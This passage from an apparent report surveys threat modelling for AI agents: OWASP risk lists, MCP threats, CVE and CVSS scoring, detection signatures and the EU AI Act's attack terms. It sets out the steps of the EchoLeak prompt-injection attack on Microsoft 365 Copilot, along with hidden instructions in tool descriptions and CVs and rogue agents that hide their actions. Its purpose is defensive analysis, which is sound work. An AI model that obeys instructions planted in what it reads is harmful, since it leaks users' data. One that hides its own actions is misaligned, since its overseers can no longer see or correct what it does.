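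The name STRIDE-AI also causes some confusion, because two methods share it. *AegisShield* (2025) describes the earlier one, which Mauri and Damiani published in 2022 for machine-learning systems in general. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (Von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) criticised that method for its manual mapping and for an evaluation that used a single case and no users. The 2026 method is more automated, but its evaluation has much the same weakness.

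### Dividing the system into layers

MAESTRO, from the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents and users. A team looks for threats within each layer, then for threats that cross layers. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) applies MAESTRO to an agent that monitors networks, and argues that STRIDE and the OWASP lists give no way to trace a threat through an agent's memory, planning and use of tools.

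The layers help most with the altered memory. The team would trace the supplier's text from the outside world through the agent framework into stored data, and then into a payment. The layers help less with the false answer, because although they help the team decide where to put a check, a team that only looks for attacks will not think to add one.

The most detailed example is *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), which uses MAESTRO to catalogue 48 threats to AP2, Google's protocol for letting AI agents pay for things. It rates eight of them as high-risk in at least one way of deploying the protocol. AP2 protects each purchase with signed authorisations, but the authorised-file problem applies here too. The paper found that an attacker may not need to forge an authorisation, because manipulating what the agent reads beforehand can produce a validly signed purchase that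 the user never wanted.

Aviv and colleagues also listed 11 attack surfaces and 18 capabilities that an attacker might have, and built a test system. A study like this takes much longer than going through STRIDE's six categories on a whiteboard, so it is hard to say how much of the catalogue is due to MAESTRO and how much to the extra effort.

### How 38 threats spread over six categories

Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server describes each tool in ordinary language, and the model reads these descriptions to choose which tools to use. Anyone who can edit a description can therefore influence the agent without changing any code. In *MCP-38*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) searched the protocol's parts for ways to abuse them and dropped candidates that nobody had shown to work in a laboratory or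 in real use. They assigned the remaining 38 threats to STRIDE's categories.

| STRIDE category | Threats | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 16 | A tool's description contains hidden instructions |
| Information disclosure | 12 | An agent combines harmless facts from several tools into a sensitive one |
| Elevation of privilege | 11 | Constant requests for approval teach users to approve without reading |
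| Spoofing | 9 | A malicious tool takes a name similar to a trusted one's |
| Denial of service | 4 | An attacker traps an agent in an expensive loop |
| Repudiation | 3 | No log shows what an agent did |

The numbers add up to 55 because 15 of the threats belong to more than one category. Every threat belongs to at least one. *MCPThreatHive* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes STRIDE as a useful backbone but adds that it does not naturally capture attacks on a model's reasoning.

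The totals depend a good deal on how the researchers named and divided the attacks. "Resource content poisoning", which hides instructions in a file or web page, counts as tampering. "Indirect prompt injection", which hides instructions in outside data, counts as information disclosure, even though the two descriptions are nearly the same. Tampering also covers very different problems. A programmer can correct careless handling of a message channel but mostly cannot correct the gradual persuasion of an agent to pursue a new goal.

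Shen and colleagues therefore also sort the threats into five groups by the kind of countermeasure they need. For example, one group needs checks on the text that describes tools, and another needs enforced limits on what an agent may do. This grouping gives a team the guidance on remedies that STRIDE's categories were meant to provide. None of the 38 threats is simply a false answer.

### How OWASP ranks ten risks

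OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation best known for its list of the ten most serious web security risks. It now publishes two such lists for AI. One, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, covers software that contains a large language model (LLM). Its third edition appeared in August 2026.

For the OWASP LLM Top 10, hundreds of practitioners vote on which risks matter most. Earlier editions relied on their judgement alone. For 2026 the project also gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI, and automated classifiers sorted the 6,639 that had enough detail. The vote counted for three-quarters of the result and the incidents for one-quarter. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the project leads did not want "one noisy year of data" to overturn practitioners' judgement. Invicti's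 *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a vendor's summary, lists the changes in rank.

| Risk | 2025 | 2026 | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, outside the top ten on incidents alone |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Vote and incidents agree |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | More tools, permissions or independence than the task needs |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | Compromised models, data or software from others |
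| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | Now includes corrupted fine-tuning |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | Voters worried more about runaway costs |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom of the vote, near the top on incidents |
| Hidden context exposure | 7 | 8 | Formerly only the leaking of system prompts |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | Flaws in the index used to find documents |
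| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | Other software trusts a model's output without checking it |

OWASP attributes the low number of prompt injection attacks in public databases to a "defense effect", meaning that teams work so hard to block these attacks that few successful ones are recorded. That may be part of the reason, but the data cannot confirm it. The count would also be low if victims failed to notice attacks or did not disclose them, if the databases classified thefts by what was stolen rather than how, or if criminals still seldom used the technique.

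The published weights do not fully explain the ranking either. If OWASP had taken a weighted average of the ranks, prompt injection would have scored at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure would have scored 2 and come first, assuming it ranked second on both measures. OWASP must have combined the measures in some other way, perhaps by using the size of prompt injection's lead in the vote.

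Misinformation had the widest gap in the other direction. The voters are mostly security people, who are trained to think about attackers, and a false answer usually has no attacker. The incident records suggest that voters underrate it, but those records are biased too, because journalists can find a chatbot's false statement more easily than a quiet theft. The quarter-weight is a reasonable compromise between two flawed sources.

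### A second list for agents

In December 2025 OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, describe how hundreds of contributors commented on drafts, and how a board with members from NIST, Microsoft and the Alan Turing Institute, among others, reviewed them. Since this is still the only edition, nothing has yet moved. The ten entries are:

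1. Agent goal hijack: hostile text changes what the agent is working towards.
2. Tool misuse: the agent uses a legitimate tool destructively.
3. Identity and privilege abuse: leaked credentials let the agent act beyond its intended scope.
4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities: someone poisons a component the agent relies on.
5. Unexpected code execution: ordinary language leads the agent to run harmful code.
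6. Memory and context poisoning: planted text changes later behaviour.
7. Insecure inter-agent communication: forged messages misdirect other agents.
8. Cascading failures: one false signal spreads through automated systems.
9. Human-agent trust exploitation: a polished explanation persuades someone to approve a harmful action.
10. Rogue agents: an agent conceals what it does or acts on its own account.

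Sotiropoulos and colleagues present the entries as responses to real events and name an example for six of them. For rogue agents, they cite a much-discussed failure of a coding agent from Replit.

The agentic list suits two of the hard cases better than STRIDE does. The altered memory has its own entry, and the authorised file combines goal hijack with tool misuse. The false answer fits less well, because trust exploitation covers it only if the employee goes on to approve something. It fits better under misinformation, on the LLM list. OWASP's LLM list covers models used as components of an application, while its agentic list covers models that act, with tools and a memory. The office assistant is the second kind, but its team would need both lists.

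The 20 entries in the two OWASP lists overlap. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) reports that OWASP maps prompt injection to six of the ten agentic entries. A company that improved its defences against prompt injection would therefore be safer under several entries, but if it assigned each entry to a different person, it might build the same defence six times.

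### What a list of ten does to attention

The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) counted more than 10,000 downloads of the new edition of its LLM list in the first 48 hours. A manager who would never open ATLAS may well read a list of ten entries, which is a real gain for a company with no plan.

The fixed length also causes problems, because a new attack has to replace an entry or fit within an existing one. In 2026, most were added to existing entries. Prompt injection now includes instructions hidden in images and sound, and text that persists in an agent's memory. Each heading therefore covers more than it did, and a company that has dealt with typed instructions could mark prompt injection as handled without considering the rest. Shen and colleagues make a related criticism of the agentic list. When a tool's owner changes its behaviour after users have come to trust it, the attack falls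 under several entries, but none describes it precisely.

Ranks can also mislead because they are relative. Improper output handling fell five places even though OWASP widened its definition. Advait Patel, who leads another OWASP project, told the security company ReversingLabs that it fell because everything above it had become more urgent, not because it had become safe. It is also one of the easier risks to reduce, since ordinary software can check a model's output before using it. A team with a week available might do more good by working on output handling than on prompt injection, which still has no complete fix after years of work.

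Earlier lists may also influence the vote, because practitioners who have worked from lists headed by prompt injection are likely to have it in mind when they vote on the next one. Testing the vote against incidents partly corrects for this, and is probably the most valuable change in the 2026 edition.

OWASP's advice depends little on the order. OWASP tells developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to build a system in which a fooled model does no serious harm. This is consistent with David C's advice on confusable deputies. Larry Maccherone, the founder of a software company, objected in the same ReversingLabs article that limiting agents will also limit their ability to find and repair their own security gaps. He may be right about some coding agents, but an office assistant loses very little if it cannot send contracts to strangers.

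### Do adapted frameworks help people find more threats?

No published experiment appears to have compared what one group of analysts finds in an AI agent using plain STRIDE with what another group finds using an adapted version. The evidence is thin even for ordinary software. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared teams that examined each part of a home-monitoring system separately with teams that examined the interactions between parts. According to the summary in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), the teams looking at interactions did somewhat better, but with no significant difference in productivity or precision. The replication did not measure recall, the share of real threats that a team finds, so it cannot show what either method missed.

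*Supporting AI/ML Security Workers through an Adversarial Techniques, Tools, and Common Knowledge* (2022) reports the nearest test for AI. Six AI engineers with no security background looked for attacks on a self-driving car's vision system and ways to prevent them. One group used only a new framework modelled on ATT&CK, while the other had existing classifications and the internet. The first group named specific methods, and the second mostly named broad types such as poisoning. The paper calls for larger studies, and six people are too few to separate the framework's effect from differences in ability. People reading from a detailed catalogue would also be likely to name specific methods, whether or not those methods suit the car.

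Von der Assen and colleagues asked people to recreate an expert threat model of a healthcare platform with their tool, ThreatFinderAI. The experts then assessed these models, and the paper concludes that the tool effectively supports threat identification. Nobody attempted the task without the tool, so the study can show that people are able to use it but not that they do better with it than without it. Aviv and colleagues compared their catalogue with the output of an automated tool, STRIDE-GPT, and had eight people check its severity ratings. Neither exercise shows what analysts would find for themselves.

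*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) offers a better model for a test. It compares two threat-modelling tools on deliberately insecure applications. Because the flaws are known in advance, the researchers can see what each tool misses. An equivalent test for frameworks would need an AI agent with perhaps 20 planted weaknesses, chosen by people who did not help design any of the frameworks. Some weaknesses should involve no attacker, or the test would favour methods that consider only attacks.

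Researchers would randomly assign each analyst to a framework and give everyone the same documents and the same amount of time. Judges who did not know which framework an analyst had used would count the real threats found, the false alarms and the proposed remedies that worked. If analysts typically found half the weaknesses, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the test would need about 36 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point improvement.

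It should also include a third group that gets plain STRIDE and one page on how AI agents fail. An adapted framework gives analysts information about AI and a way to organise it, and they might do just as well with the information alone.

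## EchoLeak: vulnerability numbers, severity scores and signatures

A threat model describes what might go wrong. When someone finds an actual flaw in a product already in use, the software industry follows a routine. The flaw gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same one. An assessor rates its severity from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The vendor writes a patch and customers install it, often patching the highest-scoring flaws first. Meanwhile, security companies may write a signature, a pattern that detection tools can look for, which gives some protection to customers who have not yet patched.

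Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities issue the numbers, and many of them are vendors numbering flaws in their own products. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Ray Carney of the security company Tenable stressed that a CVE record establishes that a flaw exists, but not whether to fix it first.

The routine works best for a flaw that sits in one piece of code, behaves the same way every time and disappears when the code changes. EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, went through the routine in 2025 but only partly fitted it.

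### An email that Copilot read

Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats and adding what it finds to the model's context window. Researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal data by sending an employee a single email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives their account. In outline, the attack had four steps:

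1. The email contains instructions worded as if for the employee, and Microsoft's filter for injected prompts lets it through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot an ordinary question, and Copilot's search retrieves the email along with internal material.
3. Following the email's instructions, the model puts sensitive information into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image, which sends the information to the attacker by way of a Microsoft service that Copilot's page is allowed to contact.

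The researchers called EchoLeak "zero-click" because the employee does not have to open the email or follow a link, although the employee does have to ask Copilot something. In Ravia's account, Copilot is a confused deputy.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both disclosed it on 11 June (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited it, so EchoLeak is one of the demonstrations that make up most of the 36-entry promptware table.

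### What the fix left in place

Because Microsoft runs Copilot itself, every customer got the fix at once and had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips certain links and images from outside email, which blocks a way for data to leak out. They also write that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. This blocks a way for attackers to get in, but Copilot becomes less useful if it cannot read a supplier's email.

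Neither change enables the model to tell instructions from data, and Ravia warns that other assistants share the design flaws behind the attack. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, called EchoLeak an extended variant of thefts already seen in a dozen products. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak in 2025, and researchers found a related problem in Copilot a year later. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) describes this problem, SearchLeak, as a chain of three bugs that could have exposed emails, calendar details and files after one click on a genuine Microsoft link.

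EchoLeak's record, which the public database GCVE (2025) reproduces, shows that the routine is meant for software that customers run themselves. The field for the affected version contains only a dash. The database also gives an automated estimate of how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw in the near future. On 16 November 2026 the estimate for EchoLeak was 7.2%, higher than for 94% of vulnerabilities, although Microsoft had corrected its own service 18 months earlier. Such an estimate might make sense for software that some customers had never patched.

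### What a CVE can name

The record describes EchoLeak as "Ai command injection in M365 Copilot" and lists it under the general class of injection flaws, which also includes SQL injection. This identifies a product and a type of attack, but the underlying weakness is common to language models.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August, forbid a numbering authority from basing its decision to issue a number solely on whether a product uses AI or runs in the cloud. The authority should issue a number whether or not a fix exists, and should lean towards issuing one when in doubt. But several other rules are hard to apply to prompt injection.

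Getting past a defence that everyone knows to be imperfect does not normally count as finding a vulnerability, unless the defence is fundamentally ineffective or its code contains a specific flaw. A filter for hostile wording is clearly such a defence, so rewording an email until it got through would probably not receive a CVE number. Copilot's link filter, however, failed to recognise one way of writing a link, a specific mistake that a programmer can correct. The parts of EchoLeak that best fit the CVE system were therefore those that had least to do with the model.

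The rules also call for separate numbers for flaws that a vendor can fix independently. Ravia counted three distinct vulnerabilities in the main attack, but Microsoft issued one number for the whole chain. A single number is convenient for customers, but it doesn't show which parts of the chain Microsoft fixed. At the July forum, Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys argued that CVE information should show more clearly how flaws combine.

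The hardest case is a weakness that many products inherit from a shared component. Each product that uses the component insecurely gets its own CVE number, unless there is no secure way to use it, in which case one number covers them all. Whether language models can be used securely is disputed. David C doubts that there will be a complete fix, but CaMeL prevents many thefts. Numbering products one by one, as Microsoft did, implies that secure use is possible. A single CVE for language models' tendency to follow text they read would be accurate, but it would apply to every product built on a language model, and no patch would close it.

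NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that models should hardly ever get CVEs. It compares a model that follows a hostile prompt to the database in an SQL injection. The database works as designed, and the fault lies with the application that exposes it. NVIDIA's one exception is a model deliberately trained to contain a back door, because the poisoned weights are a particular file that users can identify and replace. The CVE Program's AI working group took a similar view in its draft guidance, which emphasised that most issues arise in applications rather than models, according to the *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025).

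This is mostly right as a rule for issuing numbers, but it gives model developers too little responsibility. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, attacks succeeded 17 times as often against the most vulnerable model as against the least vulnerable, so an application's safety depends partly on which model its developer chose. A CVE conveys this poorly because it records only that a flaw exists. Published test results would be more useful to the application's developer.

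### Which failures vendors accept

Whether a flaw gets a CVE number also depends on the vendor's policy. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems of model behaviour, and generally does not assign CVEs to flaws on its own servers. A flaw like EchoLeak in ChatGPT would therefore probably get no number. Zafran, a security company, cites seven ChatGPT issues that might have leaked personal data as examples of the kind that typically get no number.

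OpenAI's policy makes some sense, since a number is most useful to customers who have something to install. But customers may also want to know that their data was at risk, and anyone counting attacks needs a record of them. Under the CVE rules, if a vendor declines to number a flaw that is already public, a body higher up in the programme has to decide whether it is a vulnerability.

These policies also affect the statistics, and may partly explain why prompt injection ranked so low in OWASP's incident data. The way vulnerabilities are classified lowers the count further. As of November 2026, a page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, lists only 29 vulnerabilities under the standard class for prompt injection. That count omits even EchoLeak, the best-known case, because its record cites only the general class.

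*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) is the widest survey of vendors' policies. It covered 264 AI vendors, 36% of which had no public way to report a flaw. Only 48 vendors mentioned AI flaws, so the counts below are small.

| Failure | Policies accepting it | Policies excluding it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
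| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Vendors mostly accept reports of failures that resemble ordinary security breaches or threaten their own property, and exclude failures that only produce bad text. Eight vendors said the excluded problems had too little demonstrable impact, and seven said they were expected behaviour. Google rejects jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session and complete mitigation may be infeasible. Others pointed out that model failures can be hard to reproduce. These are reasonable grounds for not paying a bounty for every offensive output. They are less reassuring to an employee whose assistant misstates a contract's notice period, which most vendors would not treat as a vulnerability either. Piao and colleagues examined 320 public incidents involving these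 vendors and found that most concerned content safety.

Microsoft's severity table for AI flaws, as it stood in late 2024, classifies prompt injection by its results. An injection that steals another user's data is critical if it works without a click and important if it needs one. Microsoft treats an injection that only changes what the model writes as a content issue and assesses it separately. Classifying by results is sensible because the effects of prompt injection vary so much. Vendors still disagree about what counts as an effect. Microsoft's table puts the extraction of an assistant's hidden instructions out of scope, but the newest entry on CIRCL's page is a CVE for this kind of extraction in the product OpsTree REMS.

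Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* accepted prompt injections that were invisible to victims and changed their accounts. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the later programme excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues because it treats them as content issues. The practical difference may be small if Google still pays for the resulting theft or damage under another category.

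### One flaw, two deployments

To produce a CVSS score, an assessor chooses from a few fixed values for how easy the attack is and how much harm it does. In version 3.1, for a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component, the calculation is:

- Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction
- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]
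- Score = exploitability + impact, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rated it 7.5 (high). Both judged that an attacker could easily exploit it over a network, without privileges or help from the victim, so the exploitability subscore is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.9. Both also rated the loss of confidentiality as high, which has a value of 0.56. The NVD counted no other harm, so its impact subscore is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.6.

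Microsoft added a small loss of integrity, worth 0.7 points. It also judged that the harm spread beyond the vulnerable component, which changes the scoring formula and adds the other 1.1. That judgement depends on whether an employee's mailbox is part of Copilot or a separate system that Copilot can reach. Either answer is defensible because Copilot's purpose is to connect systems.

For SearchLeak, Microsoft instead gave the lower score, 6.5 against the NVD's 7.5. Changing the user-interaction value from "none" to "required" lowers a score of 7.5 to 6.5, so the assessors may have disagreed about whether the click counted as user interaction. Microsoft rated the flaw critical on its own scale, although 6.5 is medium under CVSS.

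The difficulty is greater when the same flaw appears in different settings. Suppose two companies use office assistants built on the same model, and the same hostile email can fool both assistants. In one company the assistant only summarises mail, so the email can falsify a summary. In the other it also searches contracts and sends messages without approval, so the email can be used to steal files too. The scores below are calculated as if the harm stays within the assistant's own system in both cases.

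| | Summaries only | Searches and sends |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of confidentiality | None | High |
| Loss of integrity | Low | Low |
| Score with low attack complexity | 5.3 (medium) | 8.2 (high) |
| Score with high attack complexity | 3.7 (low) | 6.5 (medium) |

The model has the same weakness in both columns, so no single score for the model could be right for both companies. CVSS's official solution is a set of environmental adjustments that each company can use to recalculate a score for its own systems. This works if the company knows what its assistant can reach and updates the calculation whenever someone connects another tool.

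Probability is harder to score, because attack complexity has only two values. Low complexity means roughly that an attacker can expect the attack to work every time, and high complexity means that success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. An injection that works once in 200 attempts seems to rate as high complexity, and one that works half the time might get the same rating, although it is far more dangerous to a company that receives only one such email. Even the less reliable injection has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once if an attacker sends 200 emails and the attempts are independent (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). The success rate can also change if the vendor updates the model, even when the application's code stays the same.

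### New scores and separate reports

OWASP is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Adversa AI, a security company, outlined the scheme in 2024. AIVSS combines ordinary measures such as attack complexity with measures specific to AI, and adjusts the result for how mature the exploit is and whether a remedy exists, to give a score from 0 to 10. According to Starlog, the AI measures include a model's robustness, the sensitivity of its data, the importance of the decisions it makes and its ethical implications. A wrong classification would score higher in medical diagnosis than in film recommendations.

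This accounts for the setting, which a CVSS base score mostly leaves out. However, a company that sells a model to thousands of customers does not know every decision they will use it for, so it could not fill in the form once for everyone. Including ethics also makes the total harder to interpret. A score of 8 might mean that strangers can read a company's contracts or that its recruitment tool is biased, and the company would assign these problems to different people.

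*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) proposes scores that change over time and impact measures specific to AI. A changing score would suit a case where attacks on a model succeed at different rates after each update, but someone would have to keep repeating the tests. Intigriti, which runs bug bounty programmes, recommends that where CVSS does not fit, organisations rate a flaw by the worst harm it could do to their customers. Those ratings would probably guide repairs better than CVSS, though nobody could compare them across companies. For prompt injection, it might be more useful to report the measured success rate and the tools an attacker could reach separately than to combine them into one number.

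Longpre and colleagues argued in 2025 for a separate system for disclosing AI flaws, which would also cover failures that are not security vulnerabilities. People could use it to report false answers, for example. Piao and colleagues summarise such proposals as standardised reports, legal protection for researchers, and relays that pass a report along the supply chain. A relay would be especially useful when several assistants share a weakness, because a researcher who found a way to fool one could warn the makers of the others without first identifying them all.

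One objection is that vendors could use the second channel to avoid paying for, or publishing, flaws that belong in the first. EchoLeak combined prompt injection with faults in ordinary web software, and if the report had been split between two teams, neither might have seen the whole attack. The second channel could also receive too many reports, because far more people can report a bad answer than can find a flaw in code. Participants in the July forum were already struggling with duplicate and mistaken reports written with AI.

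### Signatures for text

A signature works well when an attacker has to reuse something recognisable, as the intruders at Lockheed Martin did. Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules* (June 2026) describes an open-source project of the same name that applies this idea to AI agents. The project's rule format draws on YARA, a pattern language for malware signatures, and Sigma, a format for rules that search security logs. Each of its more than 400 rules specifies a pattern, where to look for it (such as the model's input or the details of a tool call), and test cases that the rule must pass.

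The project publishes its recall, the share of examples in a collection that the rules catch:

| Collection | Recall |
|---|---|
| Real jailbreaks gathered by garak, NVIDIA's testing tool | 98.0% |
| HackAPrompt | 66.0% |
| All garak tests | 38.5% |
| JailbreakBench | 5.0% |
| HarmBench | 2.5% |
| AdvBench | 1.3% |
| PromptBench | 0.0% |
| PromptInject | 0.0% |

Some of the low figures are less serious than they look, because AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench consist largely of harmful requests, such as questions about making weapons. The rules were not built to judge whether a request is harmful, and a plain request of that kind contains no trick for them to detect. The zero for PromptInject is more serious, because that collection consists of attempts to hijack a model's task or extract its instructions, which rules against prompt injection are meant to detect.

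Adam Lin, who maintains the project, says that every rule in these evaluations had passed its own tests. The rules match patterns in text, so they catch attacks with a fixed structure and miss the same attacks when they are reworded. The 98.0% recall shows that the patterns fit jailbreaks people have already shared, but attackers can read the rules and reword their attacks to avoid them. Recall also doesn't count false alarms, so a rule that flagged every email would score 100%.

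A rule matching typical injection phrases would probably have missed the EchoLeak email, which never mentioned AI, assistants or Copilot. A rule that checked Copilot's answers for image addresses containing company data would have had a better chance, since the attacker needed such an address to get the data out. But Microsoft's own filter had missed an alternative way of writing links.

The project recommends using the rules alongside sealed environments, tighter control of credentials and human review of risky actions. The rules address all ten categories in OWASP's agentic list and 78 of the 85 techniques in SAFE-MCP, a catalogue of attacks on agents' tool connections, but they caught nothing in PromptInject. A buyer who looked only at coverage might therefore not see the need for the other measures.

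## The EU AI Act: attack terms written into law

Companies can choose whether to use detection rules, ATLAS or an OWASP list, but the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to prepare for certain attacks. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and its fifth paragraph names the attacks. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name.

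The paragraph, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, begins with a general requirement that the system be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. It then requires providers to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for five things.

| Term | The Act's explanation | Example |
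|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Attacks that try to manipulate the training data | A spammer gets junk mail into a spam filter's training data, labelled as legitimate |
| Model poisoning | Attacks on pre-trained components used in training | A developer builds on a free model that contains a back door |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" | Stickers on a stop sign make a car's vision system see a speed limit |
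| Confidentiality attacks | None | Repeated queries reveal whether a patient's record was in the training data |
| Model flaws | None | A model has too few limits on its behaviour, and an attacker takes advantage |

High-risk systems are either part of regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, or used for purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Neither kind has to comply yet. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that an amendment of July 2026 delayed the start date by sixteen months for Annex III systems, to 2 December 2027, and by twelve months for systems in regulated products, to 2 August 2028. The duty to report serious incidents starts on the same dates, according to the central bank Latvijas Banka.

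An office assistant that only answers suppliers' mail is probably not high-risk, but it would be if the company also used it to sort job applications. Dividing that work among several agents would not necessarily avoid that classification. The law firm Arthur Cox reads the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) as covering agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose.

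### Terms from machine-learning research

Most of the Act's terms come from adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data. In 2006 Marco Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley distinguished "causative" attacks, which change what a system learns, from "exploratory" ones, which probe a trained system. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft European standard meant to support Article 15(5), still gives "causative attack" as another name for data poisoning. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify a picture, and they called the altered pictures adversarial examples. The Act explains that term in almost the same words as a 2017 OpenAI blog post.

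The Commission's first proposal, in April 2021, already listed data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws. Willison named prompt injection, which now tops OWASP's list, more than a year later. Negotiators later added model poisoning, model evasion and confidentiality attacks to the Act, but not prompt injection, although it was well known by the time they finished.

The NIST report AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), is the nearest thing the field has to a dictionary. Its taxonomy and glossary are intended to give other standards and practice guides a common language. This edition came out nine months after the Act, so lawmakers cannot have copied from it, but both draw on the same research.

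An analyst using the taxonomy asks several questions about an attack:

- What kind of system is it? Predictive AI sorts or scores things, while generative AI produces text, images or other content.
- When does the attacker act? Some attacks corrupt training and others target a finished model in use.
- What does the attacker want? For predictive AI the goals are to make the system unavailable, to spoil the integrity of its output, or to extract private information. For generative AI there is a fourth, getting the model to help with something its developer has forbidden.
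- What can the attacker control and what do they know? An attacker may control some of the training data, or may only be able to send queries. They may have the whole model or know nothing about its internals.

Someone who puts stickers on the stop sign controls the input to a deployed predictive system and uses it to attack the system's integrity. NIST calls this evasion. Someone who sends the hostile email to the office assistant attacks a deployed generative system through text the model will read, and needs to know little about the model. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and classes it separately from evasion.

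NIST's taxonomy separates an attack's method from its goal, which avoids a difficulty STRIDE had with AI agents. A hidden instruction in an email might tie up the assistant, falsify a summary or steal a contract. NIST treats these as three goals of one method, so a team can look up the method to plan its defences and the goal to judge the damage.

"Model flaws" has no counterpart among NIST's classes because it describes a weakness rather than an attack. The draft standard defines it as a deficiency in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation "that is exploited" to compromise the system, but a note to the definition adds that flaws exist independently of any attack. This leaves unclear whether a provider has to look for flaws that nobody has exploited. It probably should, since the duty includes prevention.

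### Does an obedient model make a mistake?

Suppose the company does use its assistant to sort job applications, so Article 15 applies. An applicant hides an instruction in a CV to rank that CV first. The model interprets the instruction correctly and follows it. Is the CV an input designed to make the model "make a mistake"?

On the narrow reading it is not, because in the research on adversarial examples there is a right answer and the model gets it wrong. A model that fails to recognise a stop sign because it has stickers on it has made a mistake. The hidden sentence, however, is an instruction, so a model that treats it as one has not misperceived it. The draft standard's definition is also narrow. It describes adversarial examples as inputs with "a small perturbation" that causes very different and unwanted behaviour, and its example is artificial noise that misleads an image recognition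 system.

Under the broad reading, whether an output is a mistake depends on the system's purpose. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider specifies, in sales material as well as in instructions and technical documents. It defines performance as the ability to achieve that purpose. If the provider sold the assistant to rank applicants by their qualifications, ranking one by their own hidden request is a mistake, even if the model interpreted the request correctly. This reading is stronger if the developer trained the model to put the employee's instructions above anything in a document, because the model has then failed at something it was trained to do. The draft standard also offers some support, since it defines model evasion as altering a system's "correct behaviour" on particular inputs. That would cover the CV, even though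 the Act treats adversarial examples and model evasion as the same thing.

The broad reading suits a law meant to protect people from harm, but it stretches the term to cover almost any attack delivered as input. The choice of reading makes little legal difference. The measures "shall include" those on the list, so the list is not exhaustive, and the general duty already covers outsiders who alter a system's outputs. A provider that ignored prompt injection because Article 15(5) does not name it would have a weak case. It might still argue that following instructions in text is not a vulnerability, as some vendors effectively do when they reject reports of prompt injection.

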